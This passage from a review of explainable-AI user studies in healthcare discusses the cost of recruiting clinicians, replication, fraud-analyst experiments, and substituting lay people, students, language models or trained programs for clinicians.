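| Fees and recruitment time | Not in the main text | Not in the main text |

Each of the 86 doctors prescribed for 16 patients and took about 80 seconds per patient, or roughly 31 hours for the whole group. The sessions took about 65 hours in total, so more than half of the time went on other things, presumably consent, instructions and questionnaires.

The sonographers' task was even shorter. Each participant took about 19 minutes to judge 65 images with the model's estimates, and 21 minutes when explanations were added. These two stages took all ten participants under seven hours in total. The study's first stage probably took longer, because participants also had to mark the useful parts of each image and say which features they had used.

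At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the sepsis sessions would have cost about $6,500 and the sonographers' last two stages about $660. Paying a researcher for months to prepare the study would probably cost far more. Adding participants is cheap by comparison because the interface and cases already exist. Detecting an effect as small as the one observed would take roughly 80 sonographers. They would have spent only 53 hours in total on those two stages, but it is difficult to find that many who are willing to take part.

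How hard it is to recruit clinicians depends on their profession. Jacobs and colleagues found 240 clinicians for the antidepressant experiment in two days, and their $20 gift cards would have cost $4,800 in total. Jin and colleagues took about five months to recruit 35 neurosurgeons, six of whom dropped out early. Response rates are harder to establish when researchers advertise on social media, as Jacobs and colleagues did, because they don't know how many clinicians saw the invitation and ignored it.

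A fee also doesn't cover the full cost to an employer. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) describes the logistical problems of a study that took fraud analysts away from their normal work. A hospital that releases a radiologist for an hour has to find someone else to read the scans or let them wait.

Some of the preparation is avoidable. *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers usually build an interface for a single study and very rarely share it, so the next team has to build its own.

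### Fitting a study around clinical work

Clinicians work shifts and can't easily leave a ward at a set time, so researchers tend to keep sessions short and hold them online. The sonographers could do each stage whenever it suited them, as long as they left the required gap between stages. But each extra session gives participants another chance to drop out. Researchers also lose control over participants' surroundings when sessions are online. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) warn in *How can I choose an explainer?* that distractions and connection problems can distort decision times.

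Each doctor in the sepsis study needed only one appointment, by video call or in person. To fit four conditions into 45 minutes, Nagendran and colleagues gave each doctor three patients per condition and relied on having many doctors.

Adding cases is difficult even when participants are willing. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Li, 2021) points out that people have a limited attention span, which makes a study with many questions costly to run. But if a study has only a few cases, readers may suspect the researchers picked ones where their method works well.

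It is particularly hard to include enough of the model's mistakes in a study. *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, 2025) reports on a meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, where twenty researchers met to design experiments that others could reuse. In one proposed study, experts correct a model that classifies images of tumours. The report recommends showing each expert 20 images, three of them misclassified, because more mistakes could quickly destroy participants' trust. At that rate, researchers would need 100 experts to observe 300 responses to wrong advice.

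Comparison groups require recruiting even more clinicians. In the ultrasound study, a second group to rule out practice effects would have required about ten more sonographers. A team that struggled to recruit the first ten may decide to omit the comparison group.

### What gets in the way of repeating a study

Repeating a study with new participants is the most direct way to check whether its result was a fluke. The second team needs the original interface, cases and instructions, which many researchers don't publish. Nicolson and colleagues offer their protocol and questionnaires on request, but their consent forms don't allow them to share participants' data. Another team could therefore repeat the study but not combine the individual results or check the original analysis. Nagendran and colleagues have put their data online.

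Such consent terms may be justified, because colleagues might be able to identify a participant from more detailed data. The ultrasound study had ten participants, only one of whom was a doctor, and the article already gives their age groups, regions and experience.

Repeating a study at another hospital shows whether the result holds for other staff and patients. The repeat may require new ethics approval and changes to the materials. Nagendran and colleagues had to convert their American patient records into British units, and a team in another country might have to convert them again. If the second hospital gets a different result, the cause could be the clinicians, the patients or the changes to the materials.

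*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating studies with different types of users, because differences in expertise may explain why results conflict. It notes that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts. Repeating a study with clinicians would be more informative for healthcare but much harder to arrange.

Testing a changed model differs from repeating the original study because the new model may make different mistakes and give different explanations. Models also change faster than studies are published. Jin and colleagues finished recruiting in February 2022 and published in 2024. Spitzer and colleagues published their study of GPT-4's explanations in 2026, when newer models had far surpassed it. Researchers can still repeat an old study if someone has saved the model's outputs, but the result won't show whether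 clinicians would catch the new model's mistakes.

Some healthcare studies come close to repeating earlier ones. Sivaraman and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician and showed clinicians different explanations from those in the sepsis experiment. In both studies, the program's recommendations influenced decisions and the explanations had little further effect. This agreement is encouraging because so much else differed. The two melanoma studies by Chanda and colleagues are harder to compare because the researchers changed the model, the display and the participants' task between them.

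#### Replication at the Dagstuhl seminar

Nava Tintarev, a computer scientist at Maastricht University, told the Dagstuhl seminar that few studies of explanations have been repeated. Tintarev described a series of replications on software that makes recommendations for groups, such as a restaurant for five people with different tastes. According to Stumpf and colleagues, the talk highlighted several choices researchers face in such studies, including which baseline to use, how difficult to make the task, and whether each person sees one condition or all of them.

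*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (Waterschoot and Tintarev, 2025) describes the latest study in the series, which reused an earlier procedure for inventing groups and their ratings, and earlier explanations such as "it achieves the highest total rating". The 271 participants saw either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation, or a sentence with a bar chart. They then had to work out what the software would recommend to a new group, what would change a recommendation, and whether a recommendation was wrong. Neither type of explanation improved their answers or their sense of understanding.

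*Consensus vs. Dissent* (2026) reused the code and procedure from earlier work to study a system in which a language model helps choose how to combine a group's preferences. It was more an extension than a strict repeat, because the earlier studies had asked whether people found the recommendations fair and satisfactory. Still, it shows how a shared procedure can support later studies.

Inconsistent definitions are another obstacle. Timo Speith of the University of Bayreuth told the seminar that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for judging explanations, some of which overlapped or were the same property under different names. Two teams can therefore believe they have measured the same property when they have measured different ones.

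### Two experiments on card fraud

A study from outside medicine shows how much a result can depend on the design. Jesus and colleagues had three professional analysts review online purchases that a fraud-detection model was unsure about. In the first stage, the analysts saw only the details of each purchase. The second stage added the model's risk score, and the third added a feature-importance explanation produced by SHAP, LIME or TreeInterpreter. The analysts reviewed 200 purchases in each of the first two stages and 300 with each type of explanation. The researchers call the figure of 200 a compromise between rigour and constraints such as the analysts' availability.

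Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, report a second experiment with the same three analysts, who reviewed purchases they hadn't seen before. The researchers made several changes to bring the task closer to the analysts' real work and to strengthen the comparison:

- Fraud made up 15% of the purchases, the actual rate, instead of 50%.
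- Analysts could pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they can at work.
- Each condition had 500 purchases.
- Two placebo conditions showed explanations made of random or irrelevant features, such as the last two digits of an internet address.
- The main outcome was the share of possible revenue lost through mistakes.

The last change matters because some mistakes cost more than others. Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that approving a fraud costs three times the value of the purchase, while blocking a genuine customer costs 0.8 times its value. A correctly approved purchase is worth four times its value, since the customer will probably return. Suppose an analyst reviews five $100 purchases, one of them fraudulent. Perfect decisions would be worth $1,600. One mistake of either kind would lower the analyst's accuracy to 80%, but blocking a genuine customer loses $80, or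 5% of the $1,600, while approving the fraud loses $300, or 19%.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, first experiment | Accuracy, second experiment | Revenue lost, second experiment | Time per purchase, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
| Details and score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 seconds |
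| Details, score and placebo | – | 81–83% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 seconds |

From the first experiment, a company might have concluded that the score made analysts less accurate and that explanations partly offset the loss. From the second, it would have concluded that the score helped and that explanations only slowed analysts down. The real explanations did no better than the placebos.

The two experiments differ less in the effect of explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the first experiment found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, but Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. Neither experiment, then, provides good evidence that explanations made analysts more accurate. The effect of the score did reverse, from significantly lowering accuracy in the first experiment (by the lenient threshold the researchers used) to significantly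 raising it in the second.

The researchers made all the changes at once, so nobody can tell which one caused the reversal. The share of fraud is a likely candidate. Someone who approved every purchase would be right 50% of the time in the first experiment and 85% in the second, so analysts who expected fraud to be rare would have done badly in the first. Experience may also have mattered, since the analysts had already worked with these explanations. In both experiments they saw the explanations last.

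Greater realism also made differences harder to detect. A condition with 500 purchases and 15% fraud contains about 75 frauds, fewer than the 100 in a balanced set of 200. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38–41% when they also saw a real explanation. A drop that large would matter to a shop, but with so few frauds it was not statistically significant.

The published decision times imply that the second experiment took each analyst about 20 hours, or 15 if those times include the ten-minute penalty that the researchers added whenever an analyst passed a purchase on. The sepsis doctors each spent about 22 minutes on their decisions. The company had only three analysts for this work, so the researchers could enlarge the study only by adding purchases. The results may be a good guide for that company, but three people are too few to represent fraud analysts in general.

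### Making studies cheaper and easier to repeat

#### Sharing protocols and cases

Leguy and colleagues built free software that can run a whole study, from login to final questionnaire. Researchers describe the study in a configuration file, which takes little programming, and another team can reuse or edit that file. Leguy and colleagues tested the software by rebuilding the protocol of a published study. It displays text and images prepared in advance and never runs the model, so a saved study would still work after the developer replaced the model. The software can't reproduce a hospital's record system or help with recruitment.

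The Dagstuhl seminar produced a reusable design for studying decisions about intensive care. One bed is free, and a nurse has to choose which of ten patients should get it. The nurse decides alone, then sees the AI's ranking and decides again. Some nurses see only the ranking, while others also see one of two types of explanation. The AI is right in 80% of cases, and researchers report the results separately for correct and incorrect advice. This would properly measure how explanations affect decisions, but the design does not specify how many nurses take part or how many decisions each one makes, so two teams could follow it and still run quite different studies.

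Sharing cases would save each team from collecting its own and establishing the correct answers. To avoid testing the same few images every time, each team could draw a different sample from a large shared collection, with a few cases in common to make the studies comparable.

#### Testing in stages

Chen and Talwalkar recommend starting with cheap tests and saving experts for the explanations that pass. If a team has six explanations and needs 20 clinicians for each, testing them all takes 120 people. Screening out four first reduces that to 40.

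Chen and Talwalkar tested explanation methods for matching scientific papers with reviewers by having people who were not the usual decision-makers do a simplified version of the task. Popular methods made participants more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse. A method designed for the task, which highlighted similar passages in the paper and the reviewer's profile, led to better decisions than no highlights. The researchers could therefore drop the popular methods before asking busy conference organisers to test anything.

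An even cheaper screen uses no participants. Researchers train a program to make the decision from the information users would see, including the explanation. If the explanation doesn't help the program, it may contain little that would help a person. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied this screen to the fraud task, and in some of the simulations LIME did worse than the other two methods. Analysts had also lost the most revenue with LIME. This only weakly supports the screen, because the differences between explanations in the analysts' experiment were not significant and the simulation came out after those results.

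Any screening test can discard an explanation that should have been kept. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, asking people to predict the AI's answer gave misleading results about which explanation helped them judge meals. A simplified version of the real decision is probably a safer screening test than a different task.

#### Recruiting across hospitals

Several hospitals could maintain a joint panel of clinicians who agree to take part in a few short studies a year. Researchers would not have to recruit from scratch each time, and they would know how many people had declined. Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 clinicians from 13 American states for a single experiment, so large studies across many sites are feasible, although theirs did not use a standing panel.

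Panel members would gradually become experienced at judging explanations, as the fraud analysts may have done. Researchers could limit this by replacing some members each year and recording which studies each person had joined. They could also study how that experience develops, because a panel is one of the few practical ways to follow the same clinicians over months.

#### Preregistration

Preregistration costs little and needs no extra participants. Waterschoot and Tintarev preregistered their hypotheses, including that explanations would improve understanding. When that prediction failed, readers could see that it had been the main question and not one of many comparisons.

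Without a fixed plan for the second fraud experiment, Amarasinghe and colleagues chose the cost of each type of mistake after it had ended, partly by consulting the analysts. The values seem reasonable, and other values might well have led to the same conclusion, since the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy either. But a reader can't rule out that the choice affected the result. In a medical study, researchers would have to decide how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to order an unnecessary biopsy, and they should do so before anyone has seen the data.

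## Lay people, students and language models in place of clinicians

Because clinicians are hard to recruit, researchers often test medical explanations on lay people or students, and some have replaced participants with software. Patients are the right people to test a tool on if they will be the ones using it, but applying results from lay people to clinicians is a problem because clinicians know far more about the cases.

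### Students playing patients

Alam and Mueller (2021), in *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, tested explanations for a patient app on 80 American undergraduates who were not ill. The students played a patient with abdominal pain, diarrhoea and joint pain who consulted a simulated AI called MediBot over six imaginary weeks. MediBot first diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely cause. When the patient did not recover, it ordered more tests and changed the diagnosis to coeliac disease, which was correct. The session took about 20 minutes, with crosswords to mark the passing weeks.

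One group got no explanations. A second got a tutorial at the start on how MediBot makes diagnoses and why its first one may be wrong. A third saw a weekly chart of how likely each disease was, with a short text. The weekly explanations helped most around the change of diagnosis, when satisfaction fell in the other two groups. Students who had taken the tutorial still understood better than the first group why MediBot had changed its diagnosis. In a second experiment, with 113 students, written reasons alone did no better than no explanation on most ratings. Reasons combined with charts or past cases raised satisfaction and trust, again mainly while the diagnosis was in doubt.

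A developer could use these results to decide when a patient app should show explanations. They are weaker evidence on whether explanations are good for patients, because MediBot was always about to find the right diagnosis. If explanations persuade a patient to stay with an app that is wrong, the patient may put off seeing a doctor. Alam and Mueller warn against treating patients' satisfaction as a sign that a system is accurate. Their experiments provide almost no evidence about clinicians, who might have tested for coeliac disease sooner.

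### Lay people judging X-rays

*GANterfactual* also tested explanations on lay users. The researchers trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and recruited 118 people online, only eight of whom reported experience in healthcare. Each participant saw one of three types of explanation. Two were heatmaps: LIME, which highlights whole patches of the image, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which colours individual pixels. The third was a counterfactual, usually the same X-ray with the lungs made cloudier or clearer. Participants used a slider to blend the explanation into the original image and then predicted the AI's answer for 12 X-rays.

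People shown counterfactuals predicted about one and a half standard deviations better than people shown either heatmap. They were also more satisfied, and more of them correctly described the AI as detecting cloudy areas. They trusted the AI more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group did.

Some of the advantage in predicting the AI's decisions may come from a clue in the counterfactuals. The software altered each X-ray toward the opposite of the AI's decision. If the slider made the lungs clearer, the AI had probably said pneumonia, and if it made them cloudier, the AI had probably said healthy. A participant who spotted this could predict well without understanding much else about the AI. In a clinic the AI's answer is already on the screen, so the clue would not help.

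The trust result is even harder to apply to clinicians. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was wrong on six of the 12. Participants learned each of the AI's decisions, but few lay people could have noticed that half were wrong. Radiologists might well have noticed, and a clearer view of the AI's reasoning might then have lowered their trust.

All the researchers' hypotheses were about non-experts, and they warn that experts may find the altered images exaggerated. The review by Din and colleagues, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, misreports two of the results. Counterfactuals beat only one of the two heatmaps on trust, not both as the review reports. The review also reports that participants preferred counterfactuals, but each participant saw only one type of explanation, so none could compare them.

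### How knowledge changes the result

*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) provides direct evidence that knowledge of the subject makes a difference. The study used two invented apps, one that judged whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving and one that judged whether a chemical was safe to handle. Both apps used the same cases with different labels. A person's weight in the alcohol app became an "occupational exposure limit" in the chemical app, and a full or empty stomach became a technical rating.

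When the apps were right, people found the explanations more helpful for alcohol than for chemicals. They also predicted 66% of the alcohol app's decisions correctly, compared with 56% for the chemical app. In two further experiments, the researchers reversed every decision. People then found the explanations less helpful for alcohol, and their answers matched the app's less often. Most adults can see that an empty stomach is a bad reason for being under the limit, but few can tell whether a "PNEC rating of EC10" makes a chemical safe.

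A lay person looking at an X-ray, much like someone judging the chemicals, lacks the knowledge that would let a radiologist object. One intensive care clinician rejected the AI's advice because of a low urea reading that a lay participant would have had no reason to question. Lay people are better substitutes when the question doesn't depend on medical knowledge, such as whether users can tell which colour on a heatmap means "important".

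### Students about to qualify

Students in a health profession know more than lay people. For *Describe or Direct?*, O'Callahan, Sitters and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 final-year medical imaging students in New Zealand, who had each spent about 43 weeks on clinical placements. The students had to repair staff rosters that broke a rule, such as a staffing requirement. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, turned the rostering software's output into either a description of the problem or a set of proposed solutions. Each student worked through 20 problems, alternating between the two formats.

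When given proposed solutions, students asked for a new explanation less often and trusted the system slightly more. They also finished faster and made fewer failed attempts, but those differences could be due to chance. Every problem came with some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations helped. A proposed solution is also closer to advice than to an explanation of what the software did.

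O'Callahan and colleagues chose students partly because they had no experience of drawing up rosters, a job senior staff normally do. The students are therefore worse substitutes here than in an image-reading study, where they could reasonably stand in for newly qualified radiographers. The group discussions are more useful. Students noticed that the language model sometimes invented facts, and one began to use its suggestions only to locate the problem. Several hesitated over changes that seemed unfair to an imaginary colleague. Designers can plan for these reactions, although an experienced manager may react differently.

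### Seven language models as participants

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues reran the first experiment by Celar and Byrne with seven language models in place of its 177 online participants.

In the original, each participant used either the alcohol app or the chemical app and saw either counterfactual explanations ("would have been over the limit if...") or causal ones ("was under the limit because..."). They rated how helpful the explanation was in 16 cases. They then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases, without explanations, and said how confident they were. With three outcomes and three statistical tests for each, the experiment had nine results:

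| Outcome | Type of explanation | Familiarity of the subject | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Counterfactual rated higher | Alcohol rated higher | No significant effect |
| Correct predictions | No significant effect | Alcohol higher | No significant effect |
| Confidence | No significant effect | Alcohol higher | No significant effect |

The researchers gave the models the same cases and answer options. In one setting, the model kept the whole conversation in memory, as a person remembers earlier cases. In the other, it answered each question in isolation. The isolated model would have had no access to its prediction when rating its confidence, and no earlier cases to learn from, so the researchers kept each prediction together with its confidence question and supplied the first 16 cases as worked examples.

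They also compared treating each run of a model as a separate participant with averaging several runs into one participant. Averaging brought the results closer to the human study in 11 of 14 comparisons and made no difference in the other three. Models with memory generally did better than models without it, but were less consistent.

#### Matching conclusions and matching ratings

A simulation can reach a study's conclusions without reproducing its ratings. Suppose people give counterfactual explanations an average of 3.6 out of 5 and causal ones 3.2, while a model gives them 4.5 and 4.1. The model's ratings have the same order and the same 0.4-point gap, but both are 0.9 points too high. They may be good enough for choosing between two designs, but not for deciding whether clinicians would find either one acceptable.

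Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini did best on conclusions, each matching six of the nine results. The other five models, including Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo, matched fewer. Larger models did not always do better. The large Qwen 2 did much better than the small one, but Llama 3 8B did better than Llama 3 70B. The researchers draw no strong conclusions from GPT-4o Mini or either Mistral model because those models' answers only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test.

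All the models did best on predictions and worst on confidence. Qwen 2 72B matched all three results for predictions and three of the six for helpfulness and confidence. Its individual ratings were closest to people's for helpfulness and furthest from them for confidence, especially with the chemical app.

The best models matched six of the nine original results, but a simulation that never found any effect could have matched about five, because five of the original results were non-significant. This comparison is rough, since the scoring also took the average answers into account, but it suggests that even the best models added little. No clinician took part in the original study, so the simulation could not show whether a language model can stand in for one.

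### Newer models and better tests

Current models are far more capable than these seven, but they may not simulate people better. People predicted only 66% and 56% of the apps' decisions correctly, so a realistic substitute has to make a similar number of mistakes. A model that can infer the alcohol formula from the examples will make too few mistakes.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the approach to 14 models that can process images, and compares how they rank explanations with human findings from five studies. It also explains that a model with inaccurate ratings can still rank explanations correctly, as long as its errors differ less between explanations than people's ratings do. If people rate one heatmap 3.6 and another 3.3, a model that adds 0.8 to both still ranks them correctly. If it adds 0.2 to the first and 0.7 to the second, the scores become 3.8 and 4.0 and the order reverses.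 Since explanation effects tend to be small, even slightly uneven errors could put the wrong explanation first.

Other recent tests give mixed support. *Do Language Model Agents Align with Humans in Rating Visualizations?* (2025) reports a rerun, using language models, of six studies in which people had rated charts and other visual displays. The simulated ratings were closer to the human ones when experts had been more confident beforehand about the results, so simulation seems most reliable when researchers need it least. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, compared 30 people with GPT-4o, an older model, and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's judgments.

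Neither study compared simulated clinicians with real ones, but *ConSim* (2025) already uses simulated users to test explanations on a large scale, as a first step before human studies. It cites an experiment by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues as showing that conclusions from simulated users tend to agree with those from people, but one experiment is limited evidence for such a general claim.

#### Answers the model already knows

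Celar and Byrne published their paper in March 2023 and put the data online. A model trained after that could have been trained on the results and repeated them. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which would make their matches with the human results meaningless as a test. The safest check is to run the simulation and publish its predictions before collecting the human data.

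#### Participants who are too alike

A statistical test uses the variation among people's ratings to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. Suppose two groups of 45 people rate two explanations, and the average ratings differ by 0.1 on a five-point scale. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, the difference could easily be due to chance. If 90 simulated participants replace these people and the standard deviation falls to 0.2, the same difference is statistically significant. Averaging several runs into one participant worsens this problem by making the ratings even more alike, although it improved the match with the human study.

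Too little variation would also hide the differences in how individual clinicians respond to explanations, which clinician studies most need to measure. Ten copies of an average sonographer would all respond alike, so researchers would not learn that explanations can lead some people to reject the model entirely, as happened in the ultrasound study.

Random assignment can also fail when language models simulate the participants. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such an experiment is really an observational study. This could happen if the explanation changes what kind of person the model simulates. A detailed technical explanation might lead it to answer as a specialist, and a simple one as a beginner. The difference between the answers would then reflect the simulated people as well as the explanations.

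### When simulated data count as evidence

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, 2026) distinguishes two ways of dealing with these faults. Researchers can adjust the prompts or retrain the model until its answers resemble people's, which is useful for exploring ideas but guarantees nothing about the next study. Or they can collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation statistically. The second method can support firm conclusions if its assumptions hold, and it may cost less than using only human participants.

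A simple version of the correction is:

**corrected effect = simulated effect on all cases + average of (human effect − simulated effect) on shared cases**

In an invented example, simulated sonographers improve by 3 days with explanations across 500 scans. On 50 of those scans, simulated sonographers improve by 2.5 days and real ones by 1 day. The simulation overstates the improvement by 1.5 days, so the corrected estimate is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 days.

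The correction can't be more precise than the human data it is based on. Adding scans, real or simulated, does little to reduce uncertainty that comes from differences between sonographers. The method should work best when clinicians respond similarly but researchers need many more cases than clinicians have time to judge.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) recommends a similar procedure, in which researchers use language models only to estimate averages, and only after checking them against people. It excludes the behaviour of individuals, as well as safety-critical claims that two conditions are equivalent, unless researchers have checked those claims independently with people. One such claim would be that clinicians accept no more of the AI's mistakes with a new explanation than with the old one.

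### Programs trained to do the task

A cheaper substitute is a program that learns from examples labelled with the correct answer instead of imitating people. Researchers then test it on new examples. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes this method, the basis of the participant-free screen that researchers later tried on card fraud.

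The researchers compared such programs with people on three tasks. The explanations included LIME and SHAP, which score each input, Anchors, which gives if-then rules, and GAM, a type of model simple enough to display the effect of each input. The human results for the first task came from an earlier study, and for each of the other two tasks they recruited 80 online workers, 20 per condition. The table shows the programs' accuracy with the most data they received.

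| Task | What the user sees | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
| Say whether raising one input would raise the output | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect a fault in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
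| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Model's prediction only | 67% | 41% |

Large differences carried over from programs to people. For both, LIME was clearly best in the second task and clearly worse than SHAP and GAM in the third. Small differences did not carry over. In the second task, the program did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse, although that difference could be due to chance.

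The programs were also far more accurate than people, partly because they could learn from up to 1,000 examples in the first two tasks. The online workers in the second task had only 15 practice questions, and some of those who saw LIME explanations never learned to use them. Chen and colleagues therefore advise against using a program's accuracy to predict people's accuracy. Their programs also have no human biases, so they can't show whether a convincing explanation would lead a clinician to accept wrong advice.

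For the fetal-age model, researchers could train one program on scans and the model's estimates, and another on the same data plus heatmaps. If the second program were no more accurate than the first, that would be a warning sign, but not proof that the heatmaps were useless. A program processes every pixel, so it may gain nothing from a heatmap that mainly keeps people from overlooking something.

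### Piloting, screening and replacing people

Piloting is the best-supported use of these substitutes. In the pilot for *GANterfactual*, ten people tried the task. Heatmaps that also marked evidence against the AI's answer confused them, so the researchers removed those marks. They also tended to assume that the AI reasoned as they did, so the main study asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the AI's. Lay people can reveal problems like these before any clinician takes part. Language models may also help find unclear instructions, but a model that reads text directly won't reveal that a button is hard to find.

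Using substitutes to screen explanations has some support when they do the same task as the clinician and the differences between explanations are large. Researchers could use a trained program to drop the worst of six explanations and keep any that score close together. Lay people can help with screening if the task needs no medical knowledge. The case is weaker for language models, because the best match in the 2024 test was only slightly better than finding no effects.

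The evidence doesn't support replacing clinicians in the final test. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest using language models to refine a tool before experts see it, and accept that simulations can't measure clinicians' real trust. Their own simulation also saved little. Celar and Byrne paid their participants £1.50 each, about £270 in total, while the simulation took about 76 hours on a server with four graphics processors, not counting GPT-4o Mini.

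Simulation could save much more with clinicians, so it's worth testing there. The sepsis experiment is a good place to start because its data are online. Researchers could check whether simulated doctors shift their doses as much as the 86 real ones did, and whether they disagree with each other as widely. Because the published results may be in the models' training data, researchers would have to confirm a good match on an unpublished study.
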